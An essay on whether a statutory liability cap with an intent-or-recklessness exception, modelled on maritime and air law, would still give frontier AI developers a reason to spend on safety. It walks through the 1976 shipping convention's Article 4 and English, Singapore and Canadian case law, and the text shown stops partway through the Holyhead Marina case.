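# Whether capped liability with a recklessness exception can deter catastrophic AI risk

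## What a liability cap is and what can break it

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a liable party must pay for one event. Shipowners have had such caps for centuries. When a ship sinks, burns or runs into a bridge, its owner can usually limit what they pay to a sum that a statute or treaty fixes in advance, and the victims bear the remaining loss. Most caps come with a conduct test, which defines the behaviour that removes the cap. Breaking the cap means establishing that the liable party behaved that way and therefore owes the full loss.

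A similar rule could apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose a statute limits such a company's liability for a disaster to $1 billion, unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Does the company still have reason to spend money to prevent a disaster that would cost other people $10 billion? The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would in effect set the cap at zero for a developer that met its publication requirements and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, though experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The question is somewhat urgent in the United States because regulation of frontier models is still thin, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Until that changes, regulating them falls largely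 to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

### How liability deters

The economic case for liability is that a firm which must pay for accidents will spend money to avoid them. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) writes x for a firm's spending on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes it. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the harm it causes, and nobody has to prove fault. Its own expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so it chooses the best level of care without a court or regulator having to work out what that level is.

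A liability cap can remove a developer's financial reason to pay for worthwhile safety testing. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and $30 million of extra testing would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. The testing would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so a developer liable for all the harm would pay for it. Under a $1 billion cap, the testing would reduce the developer's expected liability (what it might have to pay, weighted by the chance of each outcome) by only $10 million, so a developer that considered only damages would not test. But companies also consider their reputations. Ramakrishnan points to empirical work in which the damage a lawsuit did to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money did. A cap doesn't remove that deterrent, but its strength is hard to predict for an event as rare as a catastrophe.

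Negligence, a more common rule than strict liability, makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. In Shavell's model, both rules lead to the same level of care. If the court sets the required standard at the best level, firms meet it because they then pay nothing. But the court needs much more information under negligence, since it has to calculate the right level of care and then find out what the firm actually did. Negligence also gives a careful firm too little reason to limit how much of the risky activity it undertakes, because the firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell extends this point to any behaviour that courts would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development.

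Victims have to prove more under negligence than under strict liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) imagines researchers testing a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment measures, spreads to millions of machines and destroys a great deal of property. Under negligence, the victims would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability they would have to show only that it caused the damage. American courts reserve strict liability mostly for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and the paper describes them as hesitant to add to that list.

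A liability cap limits how much a firm can owe once it is liable under negligence or strict liability, and a legislature can attach a cap to either rule. The conduct test for breaking the cap usually requires far worse behaviour than the liability rule does. For example, a shipowner whose crew kept a poor lookout may well be liable for the resulting collision and still keep the cap.

When a firm buys liability insurance, the insurer pays much of the damages. In Shavell's account, this does not weaken the firm's incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe its care, because the premium then tracks the risk and the firm saves money by being careful. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover would create moral hazard, in which the firm has less reason to be careful because someone else bears the loss. Insurers and firms typically settle on partial cover instead, and care tends to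 fall somewhat short of the best level. Shavell still judges liability insurance socially desirable in the basic case, since victims receive full compensation anyway. That argument needs revising where the injurer cannot pay for all the harm, which is the usual situation in a catastrophe.

### How claimants share a capped fund

A shipowner's cap limits the total paid for all claims from one event. White, a barrister writing about a 2026 ruling on a North Sea collision, describes the usual procedure in England. The owner asks the Admiralty Court to declare the maximum and sets up a "limitation fund" of that size. Victims claim against the fund and share it in proportion to their established claims, as the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA v Conti 11 Container Schiffahrts-GmbH* (2025) sets out.

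Suppose the invented developer's accident happens. Hospitals lose $5 billion, an electricity company loses $3 billion and households lose $2 billion. The fund holds $1 billion against $10 billion of claims, so each claimant receives ten cents on the dollar: $500 million for the hospitals, $300 million for the electricity company and $200 million for the households. If a group of banks then proves another $10 billion of losses from the same accident, everyone's share falls to five cents on the dollar, and the hospitals receive $250 million. Once the harm exceeds the cap, each additional claim reduces what the other victims receive, and the developer pays $1 billion in damages whether the accident causes $10 billion or $20 billion of losses.

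Competition of this kind was at issue in the dispute that reached the UK Supreme Court. In 2012, an explosion on a container ship, the *MSC Flaminia*, killed three of the crew and destroyed hundreds of containers. Arbitrators awarded the ship's owner about $200 million against the container line that had chartered the ship, and the line then sought to limit its liability for several of the owner's claims. One of the owner's objections was that it would have to draw on a fund meant mainly for outsiders, such as cargo owners, leaving less for them.

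### From the value of the ship to the 1976 bargain

Early caps tied the owner's liability to the ship itself. Under several continental statutes of the seventeenth century, beginning with Hamburg's in 1603, an owner could abandon the damaged vessel to the claimants and owe them no more than its remaining value and the freight, the money earned by carrying the cargo. A wreck may be worth very little, so this cap can shrink as the accident gets worse. Britain's first statute, in 1733, used the value of the ship before the accident and covered only theft by the master or crew. Parliament said it wanted to encourage merchants to invest in ships. In 1854 it extended the cap to claims for death and injury and, for the first time, linked the amount to the ship's tonnage.

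The United States took the continental approach in its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, again to encourage investment in shipping. The Act's central provisions have changed little since (Patel 2025, *The Infamous “Titanic” Law and the Key Bridge Collapse*). A shipowner may limit its liability to the value of the vessel and its pending freight if it proves that it had no "privity or knowledge" of the negligence or defect that caused the accident. The owners of the *Titanic* relied on this Act.

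Most other maritime countries moved towards a common system by treaty. The 1957 convention, which about 46 states joined, adopted the British method of calculating the cap from tonnage. Steamship Mutual's *Limitation Of Liability In England And France* explains that an owner lost the cap if the accident resulted from its own "actual fault or privity", and that the owner had to prove otherwise to keep it. (Steamship Mutual is a P&I club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners that covers their liabilities to others.) Ships, cargoes and port installations grew more valuable while the caps stayed the same, so claimants who thought the sums unreasonably low had a strong reason to challenge them. Steamship Mutual's *The Effects on Limitation of Liability of the 1976 Limitation Convention* (1985) describes the costly and slow litigation that followed.

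The 1976 convention, which still governs in amended form, gave claimants larger funds in exchange for a cap that was harder to break. A claimant could break it only by proving that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such loss would probably result. The UK Supreme Court said the change made the cap "unbreakable in all but the most extreme of cases".

Steamship Mutual compared the total fund available to claimants under the two conventions for a ship of 10,000 tons. It rose from about 2.07 million to 5.67 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or from roughly $2.3 million to $6.2 million at December 1985 exchange rates. The fund grew by a factor of 2.74, and a new way of measuring tonnage probably raised this factor above three for most ships. Inflation soon eroded the increase, and states agreed higher amounts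 in 1996 and again in 2012.

The formula has had the same structure throughout. It starts with a fixed sum for small ships and adds an amount for each further ton, at a rate that falls as ships get larger. The amounts are higher for death and injury than for damage to property. According to IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*, a page by the United Nations shipping agency, the cap on property claims for a 100,000-ton ship is now about 45.6 million special drawing rights. The formula does not depend on what the ship is carrying or how much harm it could do.

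The higher cap and the stricter conduct test belonged together because owners and their insurers could accept a higher cap more easily if courts would rarely set it aside. The drafters of 1976 gave up the idea that an owner should stand to lose the value of the ship. According to the UK Supreme Court, they aimed instead at a figure for which insurance would be reasonably available, which also meant that insurers' money would back the claims. *Limitation of Liability from a Marine Insurance Viewpoint*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, called that figure the insurable limit, meaning the most cover that all insurers and reinsurers together can offer for one catastrophe at a realistic cost. An insurer can price a known maximum, but if courts often set that maximum aside, the insurer would face claims well above the amount it had priced and would have to charge more or offer less cover.

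IMO's *Unified Interpretation on the test for breaking the owner's right to limit* gives the same account of the negotiations. It presents the conduct test and the higher caps as parts of one package, and links the test to whether the risk could be insured at reasonable cost. It adds that the drafters matched the test to wilful misconduct, the deliberate or consciously indifferent behaviour for which an owner loses its insurance cover. States adopted this interpretation in 2021 because they were concerned that national courts might depart from the original intention, which is some reason to read it with care. But Steamship Mutual had described the same bargain in 1985, a year before the convention came into force, and had warned its members that conduct bad enough to break the new cap would also endanger their cover. It was less sure that judges would keep to the bargain once they saw the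 larger sums at stake.

### Three ceilings on what a firm pays

In shipping, the drafters deliberately set the legal cap close to what insurers could cover. In another industry, the cap and the available insurance may not match. A firm's payments can be limited by the legal cap on what it owes, by its insurance coverage, or by the value of its assets, and these three amounts may be far apart.

Give the invented developer $300 million of insurance and $2 billion of assets, and keep the legal cap at $1 billion.

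| Harm | Legal cap | Developer owes | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Holds | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $800 million | Holds | $800 million | $300 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | Holds | $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million | $9 billion |
| $10 billion | Broken; insurer pays | $10 billion | $300 million | $2 billion | $7.7 billion |
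| $10 billion | Broken; insurer refuses | $10 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Breaking the cap multiplies the developer's debt by ten, but the victims collect only about twice as much as before, and most of their loss remains unpaid. The change is greater for the developer, which loses $700 million and survives under the cap but loses everything without it.

The ceilings also differ in what can change them. A legislature can raise or abolish a legal cap, and a court can set it aside in a particular case because of how the company behaved. The insurance limit depends on what insurers will sell and what the policy excludes. The asset ceiling is the same whether the company was reckless or careful, because a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, and Shavell concludes that such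 a firm takes too little care and engages too much in risky activities. Lawmakers can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, as Shavell notes, but any realistic minimum would be too small to cover the largest harms that people fear from AI.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law gives a frontier developer no financial incentive to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed what the company is worth. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Even under strict liability with no legal cap, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would cost it everything it owns.

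## What must be proved to break a shipowner's cap

Under Article 4 of the 1976 convention, a shipowner loses the cap if a claimant proves that the loss resulted from the owner's "personal act or omission", and that the owner either intended to cause "such loss" or acted recklessly "and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". Parliament printed the convention as a schedule to the *Merchant Shipping Act 1979*, and a 1995 statute now gives it effect in English law.

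The claimant must prove both that someone whose conduct counts as the owner's caused the loss, by an act or omission, and that this person either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that loss would probably result. The owner therefore keeps the cap if they were reckless but didn't realise that loss was probable, or if they realised it but their own conduct did not cause the loss.

The convention's definition of "shipowner" includes a charterer, manager or operator, so the cap protects them as well as the ship's registered owner. It also protects the liability insurer and anyone whose conduct the shipowner is responsible for, such as the captain. Article 4 concerns the personal conduct of whoever is claiming the cap, so a captain could lose it while their employer kept it. That would seldom help the victims much, since few captains could pay for a lost tanker.

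Claimants bear the burden of proof, and English courts expect them to say which individual had the guilty state of mind. In *Holyhead Marina Ltd v Farrer & Ors (Emma)* (2020), the owners of boats damaged in a storm while moored at a marina tried to break the marina's cap. A British statute gives dock owners a cap similar to a shipowner's and applies Article 4 to it. Mr Justice Teare found the boat owners' case defective because it accused only the company. He called the allegation "a grave and serious charge", which the people accused were entitled to see in detail, and the boat owners had to amend their case to name two directors.

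### The *Solong* collision

A collision off the English coast shows how these requirements work together. Baker (2026) gave the Admiralty Court's judgment on the collision in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG v Samskip Multimodal BV* on 22 May 2026.

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the tanker *Stena Immaculate* was anchored near the mouth of the Humber, carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. At about 09:10 it came within radar range of the *Solong*, a small container ship about 9.5 nautical miles away and heading straight for it. The *Solong* held its course at a steady 16 knots through an area where ships were known to anchor, and hit the tanker's side about 37 minutes later.

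The captain, Vladimir Motin, was the only officer on watch. Mark Pernia, a seaman who was available to act as lookout, was greasing equipment at the bow, under a cover that hid the sea ahead. Motin did not call him to the bridge, steer away, slow down or sound an alarm. Pernia died in the collision or the fireball that followed. In February 2026 a jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter.

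The *Solong*'s owners asked the court to cap their liability at around $20 million for all claimants together, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision*. The tanker's owner and charterer wanted compensation for the ship, which they said was too badly damaged to be worth repairing, and for cargo and crew claims they had already settled. They argued that Article 4 removed the cap. In a limitation claim the shipowner sues and the victims are the defendants, so lawyers call this argument an Article 4 defence.

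The owners conceded that their captain had grossly failed in his duties, but Baker granted their request to strike out the defence, which means dismissing it without a trial.

### Intent and recklessness

Nobody alleged that the *Solong*'s owners wanted a collision. Claimants can rarely allege intent, because shipowners seldom have a reason to destroy ships and cargo. In *The Atlantik Confidence*, the one English case in which a claimant has broken the 1976 cap, the owner had his own ship sunk. Baker gave another example, of an owner who orders a crew to ram another boat in a dispute over fishing rights.

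Recklessness covers more conduct. Its usual definition comes from air law, because states amended the Warsaw Convention, the treaty that caps what airlines pay, in 1955 to include a very similar conduct test. In *Goldman v. Thai Airways International Ltd* (1983), a passenger was injured in turbulence after the pilot had not switched on the seat-belt sign. Lord Justice Eveleigh explained that someone is reckless if they decide to run a risk or are indifferent to whether it exists. On the trial judge's findings, the pilot had deliberately ignored instructions he knew were there to protect passengers. Eveleigh would have been prepared to call that reckless, and the passenger would have broken the airline's cap if the treaty had required nothing more.

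But the treaty also required knowledge that damage would probably result. Eveleigh would not assume the pilot knew this just because another pilot might have known it or because he should have known it.

### Knowledge that loss would probably result

The drafters of the air treaty chose this extra requirement deliberately. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Singapore Airlines Ltd and Another v Fujitsu Microelectronics (Malaysia) Sdn Bhd* (2000), describes three tests for removing the cap that delegates considered in 1955. The easiest to prove required only recklessness. Another required recklessness and that the carrier "knew or should have known" that damage could probably result. The delegates chose the hardest to prove, which required recklessness and actual knowledge that damage would probably result.

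Courts have interpreted "actually" strictly. In *Nugent v Michael Goss Aviation*, an English case about a fatal air accident, Lord Justice Auld held that the person must have appreciated the probable result when they acted. The three judges disagreed about whether forgotten knowledge counts. Lord Justice Pill thought it artificial to separate what someone is thinking from everything they know, since a driver could hardly escape blame by saying they had momentarily forgotten what a red light means. Auld and Mr Justice Dyson held that forgotten knowledge does not count, so on their view an executive who read a warning and forgot it would lack the required knowledge. Dyson accepted that this made the test very difficult to satisfy and thought its drafters had wanted it to be met only rarely.

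The law is less clear when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The trial judge in *Nugent* said that turning a blind eye would not amount to actual knowledge, and the Court of Appeal approved his statement of the law. The Singapore judges distinguished turning a blind eye, which suggests a conscious decision, from simple carelessness. They did not say that turning a blind eye would be enough to break a cap, and the question did not arise in their case.

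A court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a claimant doesn't need a confession. The Singapore judges cited an Australian case in which the airline Qantas had left a pharmaceutical company's cartons on open tarmac for about eight hours in heavy rain. Each carton had an umbrella stencilled on it to warn that water would damage the contents, the forecast was for rain, and rain had spoiled an earlier shipment in a similar way. Qantas called no witness to explain what its staff were thinking. The Australian court inferred that the person in charge had known the rain would damage the cargo.

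The same reasoning explains why *The Saint Jacques II* could go to trial. In that case, a skipper and part-owner had repeatedly sent his fishing boat the wrong way along a Dover Strait shipping lane. The more obvious a danger is, the more easily a court can infer that the person knew of it. But the court must still find that the person actually knew, not just that any sensible person would have known.

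The owner's own losses often count against the inference that it knew damage was probable. In *Holyhead Marina*, Teare noted that a shipowner who knows a collision is probable also knows that its own ship will probably be hit, and that a pilot who knows a crash is probable expects to die in it. For the cap to break, the two marina directors would have had to know they were about to lose their livelihood. Teare found this implausible, though he allowed the case to continue because he did not think he should try the facts at that stage. His reasoning depends on the wrongdoer sharing in the harm, so it would carry less weight where nearly all the harm fell on other people.

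#### How likely is "probably"?

The Singapore case shows why the word "probably" matters. In 1996, seven packages of computer chips arrived at a cargo centre in Kuala Lumpur, and one disappeared. The centre was congested and short of staff, and goods often went missing. Employees who found a package in the wrong place recorded its new position and left it there. The trial judge thought the managers must have known that this practice would probably lead to losses, and removed the cap on the airline's liability.

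The Court of Appeal restored the cap. It found no proof that the practice had caused the loss, because nobody knew what had happened to the package. It also doubted that the managers had been reckless. To assess what they knew, it compared reports of lost or damaged cargo, at most ten a day, with the 14,000 pieces the centre handled daily, a rate of about 0.07 per cent. The managers knew generally that some packages would go astray, but not that this one probably would.

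The court added that it is not enough to know that damage would probably follow if a certain risk materialised. Suppose a shipowner knows that a worn steering gear has a 5 per cent chance of failing on the next voyage, and that a failure in a crowded channel would almost certainly cause a collision. A collision on the voyage is still unlikely, so the owner would keep the cap, even though sailing may well be reckless. The hypothetical developer in the previous section is in the same position. It knew of a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident, but it did not know that the accident would probably happen, even if skipping the extra testing was reckless.

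The answer could change if a court counted the risk over many voyages. Suppose a dangerous captain has a 1 per cent chance of a collision on each trip. Over 100 trips the chance of at least one collision is about 63 per cent, so an owner who kept that captain for long enough would know that a collision was more likely than not. Baker described the case against the *Solong*'s owners as one in which a collision was probable "on one of her North Sea transits", which suggests he would have considered the voyages together. The Singapore court asked about a single package. Baker did not have to decide whether to count the voyages together, because there was no evidence that anyone in charge knew of the risk.

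### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

Gross negligence, a serious departure from reasonable care, need not involve awareness of the danger. Motin's conviction therefore could not show that he knew a collision was probable. Baker thought that the most likely explanation for the collision was that the ship was "unaware of the risk ahead". (Motin told the jury that he had seen the tanker and tried to steer around it. Baker found that account improbable, and the owners did not rely on it.)

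Wilful misconduct is closer to the Article 4 test. In *Thomas Cook Group Ltd and Ors v Air Malta Ltd* (1997), Mr Justice Cresswell collected some of the definitions judges have given it. One covers a person who "took a risk which he knew he ought not to take". Another covers someone who knows that goods may be lost and deliberately goes ahead when it is unreasonable to do so. A person can meet either definition without believing that loss is probable.

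To illustrate the difference, suppose a shipping director receives reports that one of the company's captains often leaves the bridge unattended.

| What the director does | Gross negligence? | Wilful misconduct? | Article 4 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the reports | Probably | No | No |
| Reads them, sees an unreasonable risk of collision and keeps the captain to save money | Yes | Probably | No |
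| Reads them, realises that a collision will probably happen and keeps the captain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Supreme Court of Canada applied both Article 4 and the wilful misconduct standard in *Peracomo v TELUS* (2014). According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, the majority held that Article 4 set the higher threshold. The owner kept a cap of 500,000 Canadian dollars but lost its insurance cover. The 1976 drafters had described their wording as "very near" to wilful misconduct, but the decision shows that conduct can amount to wilful misconduct without meeting Article 4.

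### The 2021 resolution

IMO Resolution A.1164(32), the interpretation of Article 4 that states adopted in December 2021, describes the cap as "virtually unbreakable". The claimant must prove a level of fault above gross negligence and comparable to wilful misconduct, serious enough to end the owner's insurance cover. They must prove both recklessness and knowledge. The conduct of the captain, crew or other employees is irrelevant.

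Some courts had been more generous to victims. Baker says the Spanish and French approach to the *Prestige* oil spill particularly concerned the states. *IMO's unified interpretations LLMC CLC conventions clarify right to limit liability*, by the marine insurer Gard, adds a Greek case in which the judges treated a captain's reckless act as enough to break the owner's cap. Gard also credits much of the preparatory work to the International Group of P&I Clubs and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represent the insurers and shipowners who gain from a strong cap. IMO records that states then adopted similar resolutions for the original 1976 convention and the oil pollution treaty.

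An IMO resolution does not normally change what a treaty means. Baker gave this one legal force through the Vienna Convention, which requires courts interpreting a treaty to take account of any later agreement between its member states about interpretation. Every state party to the 1976 convention had attended the IMO session except Niue, Samoa and Syria. Baker inferred that those three had received copies of the resolution and, with no evidence that they had objected, treated them as having accepted it too. The tanker's lawyers did not dispute this step, so another court might examine it more closely if a claimant did.

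The resolution probably changed little in England, Australia, Canada and Hong Kong, where judges already required both recklessness and actual knowledge. It should matter more in countries where a captain's behaviour had sometimes been enough to break the cap. Even in England, it left Baker to decide which loss the owner must have known was probable and whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Which loss the owner must have foreseen

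The *Solong*'s owners hoped to win on the words "such loss" alone. They argued that the phrase meant the very loss that occurred, so the claimants had to prove that the owners knew the *Solong* would probably hit the *Stena Immaculate* in particular, which the claimants had never alleged. The claimants argued that the owners only had to know that a collision with some ship was probable.

The owners took their reading from *The Leerort*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001. The container ship *Zim Piraeus* had run into the *Leerort*, which was moored at a terminal, and the *Leerort* flooded and settled on the bottom. Cargo owners argued that they could break the cap by showing that the shipowner had foreseen property damage of any kind. Lord Phillips rejected this, saying that Article 4 required "foresight of the very loss that actually occurs", which in a collision meant knowing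 that the ship would probably hit the particular ship it did hit. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database, he thought it "perhaps arguable" that knowledge of a probable collision with any ship would be enough. He did not have to choose, because the cargo owners could not prove either.

Baker chose the wider reading and held that "such loss" means "that type of loss". He rejected the narrower reading because it would make the cap depend on facts that have nothing to do with blame, though he accepted that the words could bear either meaning and that the narrower one would make the cap slightly harder to break. If two owners each ordered their crews to ram a rival fishing boat, and one named the boat while the other let the crew choose, only the first would lose the cap under the narrower reading. Baker could see no reason for a treaty to protect the second.

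The drafting history supported Baker. A chairman's report from the 1970s explained that an owner should keep the cap if the actual loss was only a remote consequence of what they had done, even if they had expected some other loss. Baker inferred that the drafters cared about the type of loss. The drafters had also borrowed their wording from air law and earlier maritime treaties, under which it is enough to know that damage of the type suffered is probable, as in *Goldman*. Baker gave Lord Phillips's remarks in *The Leerort* little weight because they were not necessary to the decision and because Lord Phillips had not considered the intended parallel with uninsurable conduct. Baker also corrected several textbooks that cite the case as if it had settled the point in favour of the narrow reading.

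Baker's argument about the two fishing-boat owners is hard to rebut, but the question may still be open. The *Solong*'s owners won on other grounds, so a later court could say that Baker's reading was not necessary to his decision either. Teare had quoted Lord Phillips's formula with approval in *Holyhead Marina Ltd v Farrer & Ors (Emma)* only six years earlier, and the Court of Appeal could still prefer that formula.

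The wider reading also leaves courts to decide how precisely to describe a type of loss. In *The Rena*, a New Zealand case from 2013, a ship ran onto a reef and its oil drifted onto nearby beaches. Mr Justice Woodhouse did not choose between Lord Phillips's alternatives, but he held that a senior manager must at least have known that the ship would probably hit the reef, and also that oil would escape, float ashore and harm businesses on the beaches. That description is demanding, since a manager who expected a wreck might not think about businesses ashore.

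The size of the loss may also matter. The marina directors at Holyhead knew that earlier storms had caused minor damage. Teare distinguished this from knowing that a storm would probably wreck the marina and damage 89 boats. If courts treat severity as part of the type of loss, an owner's record of small accidents will not prove that it expected a very large one. Claimants would then find it hardest to break the cap after a disaster much worse than any before it, when they would gain the most from breaking it.

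### Whose act counts as the company's

The word "personal" in Article 4 makes the shipping test different from the one in air law. An airline can lose its cap if a pilot or baggage handler, in the course of their job, acts recklessly and knows that damage will probably result. A shipowner loses the cap only through its own conduct. Under the air rule, the claimants in the *Solong* case could have relied on the captain's state of mind, but they would have struggled to show he knew he would probably hit the tanker, since he apparently never noticed it.

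Most shipowners are companies, and a company acts only through people. English courts therefore look for its directing mind, a person senior enough that the law treats their acts and knowledge as the company's own. The tanker's side proposed the *Solong*'s "designated person ashore" as that person. Under the international safety code for shipping, a company should appoint someone on land who monitors the safety of each ship and has direct access to the highest level of management. The *Solong*'s owners gave evidence that they had appointed a captain with about 20 years' experience of this kind of work.

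Baker held that serving as the designated person does not make someone a directing mind. The designated person connects the ship with the decision-makers and reports problems to them, but does not make the decisions. In a very small business, the person who runs the company might also be the designated person, and their knowledge would then count because they run the company.

The plausible candidates were much higher up. Ernst Russ AG, a Hamburg company that managed 26 ships, ultimately held a majority stake in the business that owned the *Solong*. Its two top executives were also directors of the company personally liable for the shipowning partnership. The owners' lawyer accepted that the claimants would have had a viable case if they had some basis for alleging that either executive was reckless and knew that the *Solong* would probably have a collision. The claimants had no such basis,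 and they did not identify anyone below the executives who might qualify.

The exclusion of the crew's conduct does not protect an owner who knows how the crew behaves. Professor Gaskell, whom Baker followed on this point, argues in a 2022 article on the convention that the 2021 resolution does not settle who counts as the shipowner, so courts will still have to look at what people actually do in the company and what they have delegated. Baker agreed that hiring or keeping a captain known to navigate dangerously could be the owner's personal act. The cap would break only if the directing mind made that decision recklessly, knowing that the type of loss that occurred would probably result. The captain's habits would then be evidence of what the directing mind knew.

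This rule affects small and large companies very differently. The fishing company in *Peracomo* had one officer and director, who had caused the damage himself, so the trial judge readily treated his acts as the company's. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds Limitation of Liability to Be Virtually Unbreakable* notes that the company might have had a stronger claim to its cap if he had been only an employee. In a large company, the people who see a danger every day may work several levels below anyone whose knowledge counts, and their warnings must reach that level before they can affect the cap.

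Other laws can count different people's knowledge as the company's. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hoffmann's view that whose knowledge counts depends on the language and purpose of the particular rule. It also accepted that a carrier could be reckless at corporate level, for example by keeping a dangerous system in place after painful experience. A legislature could make a cap depend on what a company's safety managers knew.

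### Why the defence failed before disclosure

The tanker's side wanted the case to reach disclosure, the stage at which each side in an English case must hand over relevant documents. They argued that only the owners knew what the crew had reported to head office, and that the company's records might show its executives had been aware of the danger.

The claimants already had more evidence than most could expect. They had transcripts of the captain's criminal trial, which they said revealed startling things about how he ran the ship. The owners did not deny that this evidence gave the claimants a proper basis for arguing that his practices, or his incompetence, had made the *Solong* unseaworthy. That argument would have gone to trial if the rest of the case had been sound.

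The rest depended on a chain of inferences. The claimants argued that someone who directed the company must have known about the captain's practices, realised that they made a collision probable, and done nothing. Many safety rules say that a shipping company should have reporting procedures, so, they argued, reports of the practices would normally have reached the top. Baker saw no reason to assume that anybody had reported them, and a captain who keeps a poor watch has little reason to tell head office.

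The standard for striking out a defence is meant to protect the party with less information. The owners had to persuade Baker that the claimants had no realistic chance at trial, and he had to consider both the evidence before him and any that could reasonably be expected to emerge by then. But he required some ground for thinking that such evidence existed. He called the request for disclosure "Micawberism", after the Dickens character who is always waiting for something to turn up, and the claimants' theory "inherently fanciful". The Court of Appeal had refused a similar request in *The Leerort*, where the claimants admitted that they could not yet make an Article 4 allegation and asked to see documents first. Baker thought the two cases were materially the same, even though the tanker's side had made the allegation before asking for documents.

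This approach has a sensible purpose. If any claimant could obtain disclosure by alleging that a director must have known, every large collision would lead to an expensive search of the owner's files, and the 1976 convention would bring back much of the litigation it was meant to end. But it also makes the test harder to meet than its wording suggests. Claimants need evidence of what a few senior people knew, and the best evidence is usually in the company's own records, which they cannot see until they have some other basis for the allegation. A whistleblower, a public inquiry or a prosecution might supply one. In the *Solong* case, the captain had been prosecuted, but the evidence from that prosecution gave the claimants nothing definite to allege about the executives.

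## How often courts have broken shipowners' caps

English courts have broken the 1976 cap once. When the *Solong*'s owners sought to cap their liability, counsel searched for earlier cases and, Baker reports, found only three in which an Article 4 defence had made any progress. One defence succeeded at trial. In the other two cases, the judge refused to dismiss the defence before trial, and counsel found no later ruling that broke the cap. These numbers do not give a success rate, because Baker gave no figure for cases in which an owner claimed the cap and nobody challenged it.

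### The deliberate sinking

The bulk carrier *Atlantik Confidence* was taking steel to Oman when a fire broke out in its engine room on 30 March 2013. It sank four days later. Axa, which had insured part of the cargo, claimed about €10.2 million. The shipowner, Kairos Shipping, asked the court to cap its total liability at about £7.3 million, and Axa would have had to share that sum with several other claimants. Axa's lawyers told the judge that the gap between its claim and its share justified the cost of the case (Teare, 2016, *Kairos Shipping Ltd & Anor v Enka & Co LLC & Ors*).

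That cost must have been high. The hearing lasted six weeks and relied heavily on experts, partly because the wreck lay in deep water and nobody had inspected it. The best evidence of how the ship had flooded was a set of photographs, some of them taken by the ship's electrician. The owners didn't hand over the data showing when he took his until after the eighth day of the trial, and the naval architects then had to reconsider their work. Axa had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard. But it was accusing the owner of fraud, and in such cases English judges require proof that falls "not far short of the rigorous criminal standard".

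Axa had no direct evidence that anyone had ordered the sinking. *ATLANTIK CONFIDENCE* (2016), by HFW, the law firm that represented Axa, describes the circumstances that persuaded the judge. A few days before the fire, the ship had changed course into deeper water, farther from help. The chief engineer kept other crew members out of the engine room, and the captain sent no distress message for nearly two hours. Another ship in the fleet brought two of the company's superintendents to the scene before the salvors arrived, and neither could explain in court exactly what they had intended to do there.

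The owner also had a motive. With the ship valued at its market price, Kairos's debts exceeded its assets by over $9 million. The hull insurance paid about $22 million for a ship that had cost $15 million, and most of the money went towards the group's bank debts.

The shipowner, Kairos, could explain the sinking innocently only if an accidental fire had accidentally flooded the engine room and then two tanks on the port side. The judge, Teare, rejected that explanation and found that the captain and chief engineer had sunk the ship at the request of Ahmet Ali Agaoglu, Kairos's sole shareholder and director. Agaoglu must have known that the cargo would sink with the ship, so he had intended that loss too, and Kairos lost its cap.

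HFW called this the only time anyone had broken the convention's cap in the UK in 40 years, though the convention had been in force for only about 30 of those years. The firm did not expect many more challenges to succeed, and in the following decade none did. The case is also weak evidence of how courts treat recklessness, because Axa won by proving intent.

### Two defences that survived

The *Saint Jacques II*, a fishing boat that repeatedly sailed against the traffic in the Dover Strait, eventually hit a ship called the *Gudermes*. According to the CML CMI Database, the skipper was asleep and away from the wheelhouse in the final minutes before the collision. The *Gudermes*'s owner and the cargo owners claimed about $700,000. The fishing boat's owners sought to cap their liability at £76,000, roughly a sixth of the amount claimed.

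The fishing boat's owners conceded that the navigation had been reckless. The skipper who directed it was one of the owners, so there was no dispute about whose conduct counted. The only remaining question was whether he had realised that a collision would probably result, and in 2002 Mr Justice Gross ruled that cross-examination at trial would help to settle it. Even on these facts, the judge thought the argument for dismissing the defence deserved anxious consideration, and he expected only "truly exceptional cases" to get as far.

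The claimants in *Holyhead Marina Ltd v Farrer & Ors (Emma)* had weaker evidence. In March 2018, Storm Emma struck the marina from the north-east, where it had no shelter, and broke up its floating pontoons. A meteorologist estimated that such a storm reached the area about once in 50 years. The boat owners claimed about £5 million, and the marina asked to cap its liability at about £550,000.

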